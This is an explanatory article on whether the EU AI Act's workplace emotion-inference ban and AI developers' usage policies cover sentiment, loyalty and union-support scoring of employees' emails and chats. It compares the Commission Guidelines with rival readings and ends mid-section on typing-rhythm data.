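# Bans on inferring workers' emotions in AI usage policies and the EU AI Act, and whether they cover sentiment scoring of employee messages

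## What does it mean to score employees' messages, and which rules might forbid it?

Message scoring means using AI to analyze employees' emails and chats and give each person or group a number or label. The label might describe mood, loyalty to the employer, or anything else a manager wants to know. Setting this up now takes little effort. An employer can connect a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to its mail server and its Slack or Microsoft Teams workspace, then tell it to list staff who are unhappy, seem disloyal, or may be organizing a union.

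Two kinds of rule might forbid an employer from scoring employees' messages. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The usage policies that several AI developers set for their customers also ban inferring emotions. The bans are worded differently, and whether any of them covers written messages, as opposed to faces or voices, depends partly on how the scoring works and what it produces.

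### How software scores a message

Most message scoring grew out of sentiment analysis, which uses software to label a text as positive, negative or neutral, or to assign it an emotion such as anger. Researchers and companies have long used it on film reviews and customer feedback. There are three common ways to do it.

The simplest scoring method is a word list. Someone gives each word a fixed value, say +3 for "great" and −2 for "awful", and a program adds up the values of the words in a message. VADER and LIWC are widely used lists. As *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) points out, anyone can check which word moved the score, but the method handles context poorly.

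A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People label many texts by hand, and training adjusts a model until its outputs match their labels. Given a new message, the model returns a probability for each label, and the probabilities add up to one. Engineers often start with BERT or RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models, and train them further on labeled text ("fine-tuning").

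Small design choices affect sentiment scores. Relativity's *Sentiment analysis* explains that the company's document review software for lawyers splits each document into sentences and scores them one at a time. It skips very short positive phrases such as "thank you" and "best regards", because people write them out of politeness, but still scores short complaints such as "this stinks". That is reasonable for finding heated passages in a lawsuit, but if an employer averaged such scores over a year of someone's email, the average would include their short complaints and leave out their short courtesies.

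The newest method is to prompt a large language model without labeling any examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The employer writes an instruction, such as "Classify the mood of this message as positive, neutral or negative, and give a number from −1 to +1". *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) notes that the wording of the instruction can change the result. General models also don't always beat smaller specialized ones. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) cites work by Bucher and Martini in which smaller fine-tuned models outperformed GPT-4 and Claude on every task tried. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026), however, found some zero-shot models competitive with fine-tuned ones on software engineers' writing.

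In an invented example, an employee writes to a colleague, "Great, another reorg. At least the union rep answers my emails." The outputs below are also invented but typical of what each method can and can't return.

| Method | What the employer has set up | Output it might give |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | An entry for "great" (+3) and none for the other words | +3, positive |
| Trained classifier | A model trained on three labels | Negative 0.71, neutral 0.21, positive 0.08 |
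| Prompted language model | An instruction asking for mood (−1 to +1) and likely support for a union (0 to 100) | Frustrated, −0.6; union support 70 |

The word list misses the sarcasm. The classifier catches it if its training examples included enough similar sarcasm, but it has no output for unions because nobody trained it to produce one. The language model returns both answers because it was instructed to give both.

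With a language model, an employer can score messages for a new category by adding a sentence to the prompt, which is the main practical change these models bring. The older methods required compiling a new list or labeling a new set of examples, and few employers would have gone to that trouble to find union supporters. The resulting "70" looks like a measurement, but the model produced it the same way it produces any other text, and the score isn't based on a sample of known union supporters.

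The system then averages the message scores for each person. If an employee sends four messages in a month that score +0.2, −0.6, 0 and −0.4, that employee's mood score for the month is −0.2. A department's score is the average over all the messages its members sent, so a system that reports only on departments still scores individual people's messages. It differs from a system that reports on individuals in whether it keeps the names and who can see them.

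### What vendors sell

Employers can buy sentiment scoring ready-made. AGAT Software's *People AI Insights for HR Managers* advertises a sentiment score for each employee, taken from chats and online meetings, along with individual scorecards and a view of the "most negative/positive employees". AGAT suggests using the results in performance reviews and for spotting "unhappy and unmotivated employees". The classifier sorts conversations into negative, positive and neutral, which are coarser categories than emotions, but the company markets it as a way to learn how employees "genuinely feel".

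Other vendors report sentiment only for groups. Groov's *Employee Communication Sentiment Analysis* offers managers a daily index for each team, drawn from tools such as Slack and Teams, and Groov describes the data as fully anonymized. The security company Mimecast sells a product called Aware. According to Schwenke's *Slack Sentiment Analysis*, the software pulls conversations out of Slack, removes irrelevant material, scores each message as positive, negative or neutral, and aggregates the scores into reports. It analyzes sentiment in public channels but not in direct messages. Aware is marketed for more than measuring morale, and its listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud marketplace, offers to "detect areas of discontent, unrest, and toxicity".

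Microsoft's sentiment scoring is part of Purview Communication Compliance, a tool that checks staff messages for harassment, leaks of confidential information and similar problems, and queues those that match an employer's rules for a human reviewer. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, the queue has a sentiment column, and a negative label marks a message to review first. Only written messages get labels, not Teams transcripts or recordings. The label applies to the message rather than its author, and by default the reviewer sees a pseudonym. But the reviewer can open a view of the sender's "insider risk severity", a rating from a related product that tracks what users do with company systems and data.

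Insider risk software is the closest product on the market to a loyalty score, meaning a number or label that is supposed to show how likely someone is to leak, quit, criticize or act against the employer. Veriato, one maker, says in *Insider Risk* that its software evaluates tone and emotion in email, chat and search queries, and monitors for a drift toward "hostility, anxiety, or detachment". The software combines this with behavior and access patterns to produce a score. Veriato presents the product as useful precisely where an employee has broken no rule and older tools would raise no alert, and claims that "Sentiment analysis reveals intent". Veriato's June 2026 demonstration, *Insider Risk Management*, says the score draws on more than 130 data points and lists HR among the teams the product is for.

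None of these vendors advertises a score for union support, but the worry that security software could be used this way is not new. Christl's report on employee risk profiling for the research institute Cracked Labs has a section on the question of spying on "disgruntled employees", "internal activists" and "organized labor".

### Five test cases

"Scoring messages" covers practices that the rules may treat very differently. Five cases separate them:

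1. A monthly mood average per department, from text. Management sees that Logistics stands at −0.2, and no names.
2. A mood score per person, from text.
3. A loyalty score per person, from text.
4. A guess at each person's support for a union, from text.
5. A mood score per person, from voice on calls. The software works from how someone sounds, for instance pitch and pace.

The cases differ in ways that could affect whether a rule applies. The department average and the personal mood score come from the same messages and the same model, and differ only in the level of reporting. A loyalty score predicts what someone may do, which is arguably not an emotion, even if the software infers it from anger or detachment. The union guess concerns a belief or an affiliation. Case 5 produces the same kind of number as case 2 from a different input.

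One product can fall under two of these cases at once. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes a hypothetical sales team whose employer records and analyzes its calls. The software measures how much each person talks and listens, how positive or negative the language is, and how much enthusiasm the sales rep shows. It could score the language from a transcript, which would be a version of case 2, but it would presumably need the audio to measure enthusiasm.

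### A law and a contract

The EU AI Act is public law. Public authorities enforce it, and it applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they have agreed to it. Breaking one of its bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A usage policy is a set of private rules enforced through a contract. The services agreement that OpenAI published for business customers in May 2025 prohibits them from using the service in ways that violate the law or OpenAI's policies. OpenAI may suspend access if a customer breaks this rule, and it may end the contract if the customer doesn't fix a serious breach within thirty days of written notice. Disputes go to arbitration rather than court. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's models, including people who use Claude through another firm's product. Anthropic's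 sanctions range from a warning to termination of access. The employees whose messages go into the software are not parties to the employer's contract with the developer.

A developer can also waive its own rules. In its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI says it may grant approved partners exceptions case by case, and it tells customers that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". An employer may therefore lose its account over a lawful use, or break the law with a use the developer allows.

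A usage policy covers only the use of the company's own models, so Anthropic's policy no longer applies if an employer stops using Claude and scores messages with a simple word list on its own computers. The AI Act regulates the activity whichever company made the software, as long as the software counts as an "AI system". To count, it must infer from its input how to generate an output, and a simple word list may not qualify.

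The AI Act also assigns duties by role. The definitions, as they stand in the European Commission's *Article 3*, separate two roles that matter here:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Charging money for it makes no difference.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In all five cases the employer is a deployer.

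If an employer buys a finished scoring tool, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own tool on a language model and puts it into service under its own name can be both, because the AI Act's definition of "putting into service" includes systems built for one's own use. The company that made the language model has a third role, as the provider of what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model.

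Biometric data is personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The legislators give the face and fingerprints as examples; voice and typing rhythm are others. Much of the European argument over message scoring depends on the difference between how a person types and what they type. A sensitive trait is a personal characteristic that the law specially protects, such as union membership, political opinion, religion or health. The AI Act takes its list of these, called "special categories of personal data", from EU data protection law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left all of these definitions unchanged.

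Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity. Whether the terms allow an employer to use an off-the-shelf scoring tool may therefore depend on which company's model it runs on, which the vendor's marketing doesn't necessarily disclose.

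## What does the EU AI Act ban at work?

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act forbids placing on the market, putting into service "for this specific purpose" or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. It exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't define "emotion", "workplace" or "safety reasons".

The fullest explanation of those terms is in the Commission Guidelines, which set out how the European Commission interprets the AI Act's prohibitions. The Guidelines aren't binding; according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission approved the Guidelines in draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. *Prohibited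 practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, dates the versions in all official EU languages to 29 July 2025. Its description of the workplace ban matches the February draft, including the example of a call center that tracks its employees' anger.

According to the Commission, the ban applies only when four conditions are all met: someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it; the system infers emotions; this happens in a workplace or educational institution; and the medical and safety exception does not apply.

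The Commission generally advises interpreting the AI Act's prohibitions narrowly, because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. But it interprets the ban on inferring workers' emotions mostly broadly, reading "emotion" and "workplace" widely and the exception narrowly. The main limit it adds is that the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

### Who has to obey the ban

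A vendor places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU, including through the cloud. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use or starting to use one built in-house. "Use" covers everything afterward.

The ban therefore binds the vendor and the employer separately, whatever the vendor's terms say. The Commission counts misuse as use, so the ban would still apply to an employer that used software built for analyzing customers to infer its workers' emotions. The AI Act can also apply to companies outside the EU. If a company in Chicago scores the voices of its Dublin staff for emotion and sends the scores to their managers in Dublin, the Act applies because the system's output is used in the EU.

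Developers of general-purpose AI often can't know whether a customer is analyzing shoppers or staff, or has a medical reason. The Commission suggests that they exclude the banned use in their terms and explain it in their instructions, and expects them to act if they learn that a customer is breaking the rule. This gives developers a legal reason to put a clause about inferring emotions in their usage policies.

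The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes it as unclear whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that can infer emotions as a side function. A footnote in the Guidelines suggests that the ban may apply to a vendor merely because its tool has this capability, though that is hard to reconcile with the Commission's more lenient treatment of general-purpose systems. The ban seems to apply more clearly to an employer that switches the feature on in staff meetings, because the employer is then using an AI system to infer emotions.

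### What counts as inferring an emotion

Recital 18, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the AI Act's purpose, lists eleven emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement. The Commission treats these as examples and wants the concept of emotion understood "in a wide sense". It also says that software that finds an "angry attitude" in someone's face or voice is inferring an emotion, whatever the vendor calls the result. The Commission thinks employers may not measure boredom, motivation or job satisfaction this way either.

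The Commission applies the ban to systems that identify emotions as well as those that infer them, although the article mentions only inferring. By the Commission's definitions, a system identifies an emotion when it compares a voice or a face with an emotion that someone programmed in advance, and infers one when it works the emotion out, for instance from patterns learned from data.

The ban doesn't cover physical states, such as the pain and fatigue listed in the recital. The recital's example is a system that detects when a pilot or driver is tired, to prevent accidents. Such a system doesn't need the safety exception, because fatigue isn't an emotion under the AI Act.

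The recital also excludes the "mere detection" of obvious expressions, such as a smile, a frown, a raised voice or a whisper. In one of the Commission's examples, a TV broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera, because the count describes their faces. The ban would apply if the software concluded that a presenter was happy, because that describes a state of mind. It would also apply if software concluded from a frown or a missing smile that an employee was angry with customers.

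Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a 2025 labor-law analysis, warns that vendors could exploit this distinction by presenting a product as a smile detector when it infers what workers feel. A harder case is software that only counts smiles per hour, with a manager using the counts to decide who is unhappy. Under the recital, detecting expressions is no longer exempt when they are "used for identifying or inferring emotions", but neither the recital nor the Guidelines settle whether that includes inferences made by a person.

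Stress is another borderline case. As Wolters Kluwer points out, the AI Act doesn't classify it as an emotion or a physical state, and respondents to a consultation by the Dutch data protection authority thought it could be either. The Commission implies that the ban covers stress, because it says that general stress monitoring doesn't qualify for the medical and safety exception, which would be irrelevant if stress fell outside the ban.

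The Guidelines are less consistent on illness. The Commission says that identifying whether a person is sick isn't emotion recognition, yet it treats a system for detecting depression at work as banned. A vendor could argue that depression is a sickness, and the Guidelines contain no test for telling an illness from an emotion.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the workplace ban covers inferring intentions. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering both. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the wording seems to exclude intentions, and gives the example of software that detects from an employee's face in meetings that they intend to resign. Wolters Kluwer favors the Commission's reading because inferring workers' intentions threatens the same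 rights as inferring their emotions, in the same unequal relationship. The ban's purpose supports including intentions, but its wording supports excluding them, and a court could rule either way.

### What counts as a workplace

The Commission defines a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks assigned by their employer or by an organization they are affiliated to. This includes warehouses, shops, cars and temporary sites, and the Dutch data protection authority explicitly includes working from home. Employment status doesn't matter, so contractors, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people have the same protection as employees. So do job candidates, because the imbalance of power already exists during hiring.

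The Commission's examples show how it applies this:

| Practice | Does the ban cover it, in the Commission's view? |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition during recruitment or a probationary period | Yes |
| Inferring a hybrid team's emotional tone from voices and images on video calls | Yes, even if the aim is to prevent conflict |
| Supermarket cameras that track whether employees are happy | Yes |
| Webcams and voice recognition that track call-center employees' anger | Yes |
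| Emotion recognition for call-center employees' personal training | No, if HR never gets the results and they have no effect on the work relationship |
| Voice recognition that tracks the anger of a call center's customers | No |
| Cameras that look for suspicious customers in a supermarket or bank | No, if the system doesn't track employees and there are sufficient safeguards |

A call center may therefore analyze its customers' emotions but not its agents'. The Commission cites helping employees cope with angry callers as a legitimate purpose. But a recording normally contains both voices. The Commission accepts that security systems at stadiums and stations will sometimes pick up the emotions of people working there. It considers these systems outside the ban because assessing employees isn't their primary objective, but it requires safeguards and holds the deployer responsible for making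 sure that employees don't suffer as a result. Call centers have less of an excuse for picking up employees' emotions, since many can record the agent and the customer on separate channels and analyze only the customer's.

The Guidelines don't discuss an employer that ranks its agents by how angry their customers sound. The emotion would be the customer's, so on a literal reading the ban wouldn't apply, even though the agents would bear the consequences.

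The training example applies only if the results do not reach the people responsible for HR and do not influence assessment, promotion or anything else in the work relationship. This may be impossible in a small team where the supervisor who coaches an agent also writes that agent's annual review. Article 5(1)(f) contains exceptions for medical and safety reasons but not for training, so an employer that relies on the training example is relying on the Commission's non-binding opinion.

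### The medical and safety exception

The Commission says that burnout detection remains banned because the exception for medical uses does not cover systems that monitor general wellbeing, including stress levels, depression, motivation and job satisfaction. The exception does cover therapeutic uses, by which the Commission means the use of medical devices that carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The Commission also accepts emotion recognition that assists employees with autism or makes work more accessible to people who are blind or deaf.

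The Commission argues that exceptions to the AI Act's bans should be narrow because the Act aims for a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Wolters Kluwer adds that when an office employer monitors wellbeing, for example in a corporate wellness program, the goal is often closely linked to tracking productivity. An employer who receives an alert that someone is close to burnout also learns that this person may soon need leave.

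"Safety" means protecting life and health. The Commission explicitly excludes protecting property against theft or fraud, so a shop can't scan its cashiers' faces for nervousness to find out who is stealing. An employer may measure anxiety or boredom only where stress or lost concentration creates a specific danger, as it might for someone handling dangerous machines or chemicals. Wolters Kluwer says this could apply in construction and transport. Even when the exception applies, the employer may not reuse the data to assess anyone's performance.

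Even a use with a genuine medical or safety purpose must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on how long it lasts and whom it covers. The employer must also check whether something less intrusive would work. The Commission wants necessity judged objectively rather than by the employer's own "needs", and suggests obtaining a written expert opinion beforehand as an example of a safeguard.

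The AI Act lets member states keep or adopt rules that protect workers better, and the Commission mentions that a country could also forbid emotion recognition at work for medical purposes.

### Why the legislators banned it

*Recital 44* cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person doesn't always express them the same way. It lists the main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalizability. It also warns that the systems can discriminate and intrude on people's rights and freedoms. It adds that this intrusion, combined with the imbalance of power at work and in education, could lead to unfavorable treatment of individuals or whole groups.

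Weak science alone can't explain where the ban applies. Software that misreads an employee's voice will presumably misread a customer's too, yet the AI Act allows a company to use it on customers. The difference is that a customer can usually hang up, while an employee who objects may be risking their job. Better accuracy wouldn't remove that risk, and it would arguably make the intrusion worse.

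In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority used similar reasoning when it ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in its voice recordings. It acted under data protection law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority stressed that employees were vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendments

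The Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, did not ban emotion recognition. As eucrim's *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement* explains, the proposal classed emotion inference by law enforcement as high-risk, meaning legal but subject to strict duties. It treated certain uses in migration and border control the same way. An ordinary employer's only specific duty would have been to tell people about the system. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, objected that the risks were "anything but 'low' or 'minimal'" and called the technology a resurgence of junk science.

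The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also objected in a joint opinion of June 2021. They called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a general ban, with exceptions for certain health and research uses. The ban would have protected customers as well as workers.

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its summary of the vote. Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and educational institutions. It also proposed that an independent body check any emotion recognition systems that remained legal before they went on sale.

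The European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. This version keeps the ban for workplaces and educational institutions, drops it for law enforcement and border management, and adds the medical and safety exception. Police may therefore use some systems that employers may not, although the AI Act classes those systems as high-risk.

The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus, did not change the workplace ban. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5, with two paragraphs explaining them, and leaves point (f) unchanged. The new prohibitions concern AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union cite the spread of such systems as the reason for amending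 Article 5 and don't mention emotion recognition.

The omnibus did change when the high-risk duties begin for systems that the ban doesn't cover. An emotion recognition system that an employer uses for a real safety reason is legal but high-risk. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the high-risk duties on biometrics and employment. Until then, an employer that qualifies for the exception must meet the exception's conditions and follow the AI Act's transparency rules and other laws, such as data protection law, but not the high-risk duties.

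### A mood score from the sound of someone's voice

In test case 5, software gives each employee a mood score based on how they sound on calls. The employer uses the system, and a home where an agent takes calls still counts as a workplace. Voice counts as biometric data. Improving morale or customer service is neither a medical nor a safety reason.

The only point open to serious dispute is the word "mood". The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the AI Act doesn't distinguish mood from emotion, and considers it unclear whether the ban includes mood detection. The employer probably couldn't rely on that uncertainty. A score of −0.6 derived from pitch and pace amounts to a claim that the person feels bad, and the Commission doesn't accept "attitude" as a way around the ban, so it is unlikely to accept "mood". Case 5 is also nearly identical to the Commission's example of a call center that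 uses voice recognition to track employees' anger. On the Commission's reading, then, the AI Act bans the system in case 5.

The employer could stay outside the ban by measuring only how agents speak. Software may report that an agent spoke quickly and raised their voice four times, as long as nobody uses the figures to infer what the agent was feeling.

Reporting only team averages is less likely to avoid the ban. The Commission thinks a system that measures a crowd's general noise and mood level is outside the ban, because it doesn't infer any particular person's emotions. But it thinks the ban does cover software that infers a hybrid team's emotional tone from video calls. A tool that scores each agent's voice and then averages the scores infers individual emotions first, so it looks more like the video-call software.

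The sales-call software that Technology's Legal Edge describes would have the same problem if it measured a rep's enthusiasm from the audio, because enthusiasm is very close to "excitement", which is on the recital's list.

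## Does the AI Act's ban reach written messages?

Article 5(1)(f) bans "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" at work, without mentioning biometric data. Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", but the ban doesn't use that term. If the ban is still limited to biometric data, it stops employers from using AI to infer employees' moods from their faces or voices, but not from their emails. If the ban isn't limited in this way, it covers emails too.

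The European Commission thinks the ban covers only emotion inferences drawn from biometric data, which would exclude those drawn from the text of messages. Most published commentary agrees, though some scholars leave open the opposite view. No court seems to have decided the question.

### The Commission's argument

The Commission gives its reasons in paragraphs 244 to 252 of the Guidelines. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

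1. The ban refers to AI systems that infer emotions, not to "emotion recognition systems". The Commission admits this at the start.
2. The AI Act has other rules on inferring emotions. Annex III makes emotion recognition systems high-risk, and Article 50 requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to one. Both use the defined term, so both apply only to biometric data.
3. "For consistency reasons", the ban should have a similar scope to those other rules.
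4. The ban therefore covers only emotions inferred from biometric data.
5. The content of a written text isn't biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from it.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which the Commission supports with only one sentence, but there is more evidence for it. If the ban covered text, a company that scored its employees' emails for anger would risk the Act's highest fines. If it ran the same software on its customers' emails, none of the Act's rules on emotion recognition would apply, including the Article 50(3) duty to tell the customers. The difference is smaller for voices, because a system that the Act bans for employees is generally still high-risk when a company uses it on customers. It would be strange for the legislators to go straight from no rule to a complete ban without commenting on it.

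Someone who wants the ban to include text can reply that the legislators singled out work and education because people there can't easily refuse. They may have intended a sharp difference between employees and customers.

The Commission's example of permitted text analysis doesn't address the obvious question of whether an employer may score the sentiment of its staff's emails. The example is an AI system that infers emotions from written text "to define the style or the tone of a certain article". An editor might use such a tool before publication without learning anything about an employee's feelings.

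Even so, the Guidelines leave little doubt that the Commission considers written messages outside the ban. They exempt the tone checker because text isn't biometric data, and that reason applies equally to an email to a colleague. Paragraph 265 also lists AI systems that infer "emotions and sentiments not on the basis of biometric data" as out of scope, whatever their purpose. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's summary, repeats the tone checker example unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum leaves out the example's mention of an article and reports that inferring emotions from written text is outside the ban.

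The Guidelines misuse the term "emotion recognition system" once. Paragraph 266 says that emotion recognition systems aimed at customers fall outside the ban "whether based on biometric data or not", but under the Act's definition a system that uses no biometric data isn't an emotion recognition system. This error doesn't change how the ban applies to employees, but it shows how easily people confuse the everyday meaning of the term with the legal one.

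### The case for including text

Lawyers often assume that legislators who define a term and then use different words meant something different. The legislators used the defined term "emotion recognition system" in Annex III and Article 50, but not in Article 5(1)(f). The next ban, Article 5(1)(g), concerns sorting people into groups such as union members, and it expressly applies only to sorting based on "their biometric data". This suggests that the legislators would have written a biometric limit into Article 5(1)(f) if they had wanted one.

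In a 2024 commentary on the AI Act, Kindt and Jasserand suggested that the legislators might have chosen the different wording to prohibit emotion recognition from other sources too, such as written text, because people at work and in education are so vulnerable. The commentary came out before the Commission published its Guidelines.

The ban's purpose also supports including text. An employee who is afraid to object to voice analysis will probably be just as afraid to object to email analysis, since the same employer pays their salary and reads the results. Text analysis can reach further back, because an employer may have years of stored messages but few recorded calls. The legislators' doubts about the science aren't obviously limited to faces and voices either, since people from different cultures write differently when they are angry, and some hardly show it.

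*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) compares two hypothetical job applications in which the employer receives a score classifying the applicant as emotionally unstable. In one, software derived the score from brain signals recorded by a wearable device, and in the other, from the applicant's writing and old online posts. The accuracy, the recipient and the hiring decision are the same. A rule that depends on the source of the data may treat the two cases differently, although the applicant faces the same problem in both. Horiuchi argues that such rules can be circumvented.

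That is a good argument against having a biometric limit. It is a weaker argument that the AI Act doesn't have one, and Horiuchi's own proposal is a new trigger for regulation that applies regardless of the data's source. Horiuchi also concedes that limits tied to the source make it easier for companies and regulators to tell what the rule covers.

### What the recitals add

*Recital 18* defines emotion recognition systems by their use of biometric data, but the ban doesn't use that term, so the recital alone doesn't settle whether the ban has the same limit. However, the Commission also takes the ban's examples of emotions and its exclusions from the recital, so anyone who separates the ban from the definition has to explain why those should still apply when the biometric limit doesn't.

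Recital 44 is better evidence because it explains the ban itself. Its opening doubts about the science don't mention biometric data. The third sentence warns of discrimination and intrusion, and expressly concerns systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The fourth, on the imbalance of power, refers back to "such systems". The fifth calls for prohibiting systems meant to "detect the emotional state of individuals" at work and in education, also without mentioning biometric data.

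The recital's fifth sentence could support the broad reading if quoted alone, but it begins with "Therefore" and directly follows sentences about biometric systems. The recital explains why the legislators wanted to ban those systems and gives no separate reason for banning text analysis. This favors the Commission's reading, although a recital can only help to interpret an article and can't add a condition that the article clearly lacks.

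The history of the wording weakly supports the same conclusion. In their joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data protection bodies objected to the "use of AI to infer emotions of a natural person", which is almost exactly the phrase in Article 5(1)(f). The legislators may have borrowed it without considering text. During the negotiations, Parliament also asked to widen the definition of emotion recognition systems to include "thoughts" and "states of mind", but it still based the definition on data about people's physical, physiological or behavioral signals. So even Parliament, which had pushed for the ban, was thinking mainly of signals from the body.

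The legislators did not change point (f) in the 2026 amendments, although they knew the Commission's reading by then. They were dealing with other problems, so this is weak evidence that they approved of that reading.

### Heavy fines and narrow readings

Another argument for the Commission's reading is that courts should interpret a ban narrowly when the fines for breaking it are this high, because people should be able to tell from the law what they may not do.

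That principle helps less here than it seems to. An employer who reads only Article 5(1)(f) would conclude that the ban includes text, and would learn otherwise only from the definition of a different term. The Commission also does not read the rest of the ban narrowly. But the principle does protect employers in another way, because the Commission has said in writing since February 2025 that text is outside the ban, and it would be hard to justify heavily fining an employer for believing that.

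The Future of Privacy Forum ends up with the narrowest version of the ban. Article 5(1)(f) mentions neither intentions nor a biometric limit, yet the Forum leans toward leaving out intentions while accepting the biometric limit. It also says that recital 44 doesn't mention intentions, although the recital's third sentence does. The Commission is more consistent on this point, since it takes both the biometric limit and the word "intentions" from the definition. The Forum's result requires choosing whichever text is narrower each time, which is possible but needs its own justification.

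### Where regulators, lawyers and courts stand

In 2024, before the Commission stated the biometric limit, the Dutch data protection authority described the systems in question as ones that determine emotions and intentions from biometric data, according to the legal news service DataGuidance. Denmark's government digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, also includes the limit in its one-sentence statement of the ban in *Forbudt brug af AI*. But the agency's explanation of the ban is broader. It says in Danish that AI can't reliably infer people's emotions "from data", without specifying which data.

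Lawyers mostly agree with the regulators. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* says the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, and gives typing style as an example of such data. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) notes that the ban doesn't use the defined term, but relies on the Guidelines to interpret it. Wolters Kluwer uses the definition in Article 3(39) to explain the ban, and doesn't discuss whether the two might differ in scope.

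In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), EPIC, a privacy research center in Washington, calls for banning emotion recognition everywhere, but it describes the existing ban as one on systems that use biometric data. Although it names text as one of the four usual inputs for emotion recognition, alongside images, audio and bodily measurements, it doesn't ask the Dutch authority to read the ban as including text.

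Some researchers already rely on the limit. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) is about software that predicts how a speaker will feel later in a conversation, mostly from text. The paper says the AI Act "does not categorically cover text-only inference", but recommends telling people that the software is monitoring them.

This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests, because several of them simply report the Guidelines. The Guidelines don't bind courts, and a national court could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 5(1)(f), for instance in a dispute over a fine or an employee's claim. That doesn't seem to have happened yet. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reported no formal enforcement action over any of the Act's prohibited practices as of April 2026, so courts had little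 to review.

If a case reached court, the Commission's reading would be more likely to win. It fits the definition and the reasoning in recital 44, and it keeps the Act's rules on emotion recognition consistent with each other. But the broad reading fits the article's own wording better, and a court concerned mainly with the imbalance of power between employers and workers could adopt it without stretching the text.

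### Biometric data that doesn't identify anyone

If the Commission is right, whether the ban covers written messages depends on what counts as biometric data. The AI Act defines the term more broadly than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The two definitions are almost identical, except that the GDPR requires the data to "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person and the AI Act does not.

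Lawmakers deliberately dropped the identification requirement from the AI Act's definition of biometric data. The Commission's 2021 proposal had copied the GDPR's definition, which includes it. In a study for the European Parliament that year, Wendehorst and Duller warned that the requirement would exclude emotion recognition based on pulse, body temperature, a yawn or a trembling voice, because these signals don't identify a person. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had the requirement removed during the negotiations. A headset that detects agitation in an agent's voice can therefore use biometric data under the AI Act even if its software can't tell agents apart.

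The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission seems to have disregarded Recital 14, which says that the AI Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's. If a court restored the identification requirement, many systems for inferring emotions from faces and voices would escape the ban. But the same recital also says that biometric data can allow for the recognition of emotions, which would make little sense if the data always had to identify someone. The dispute matters for voice and typing but hardly affects the words of a message. The Commission doesn't count those as biometric data under the wider definition, and they would be even less likely to qualify under the narrower one.

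### Typing rhythm, transcripts and audio models

Someone typing a chat message produces both text and timing data, which records how long they hold each key and pause between keys. The Commission considers the timing data behavioral biometric data, like a person's gait or signature. The Guidelines say that the ban covers inferring emotions from the way someone types.

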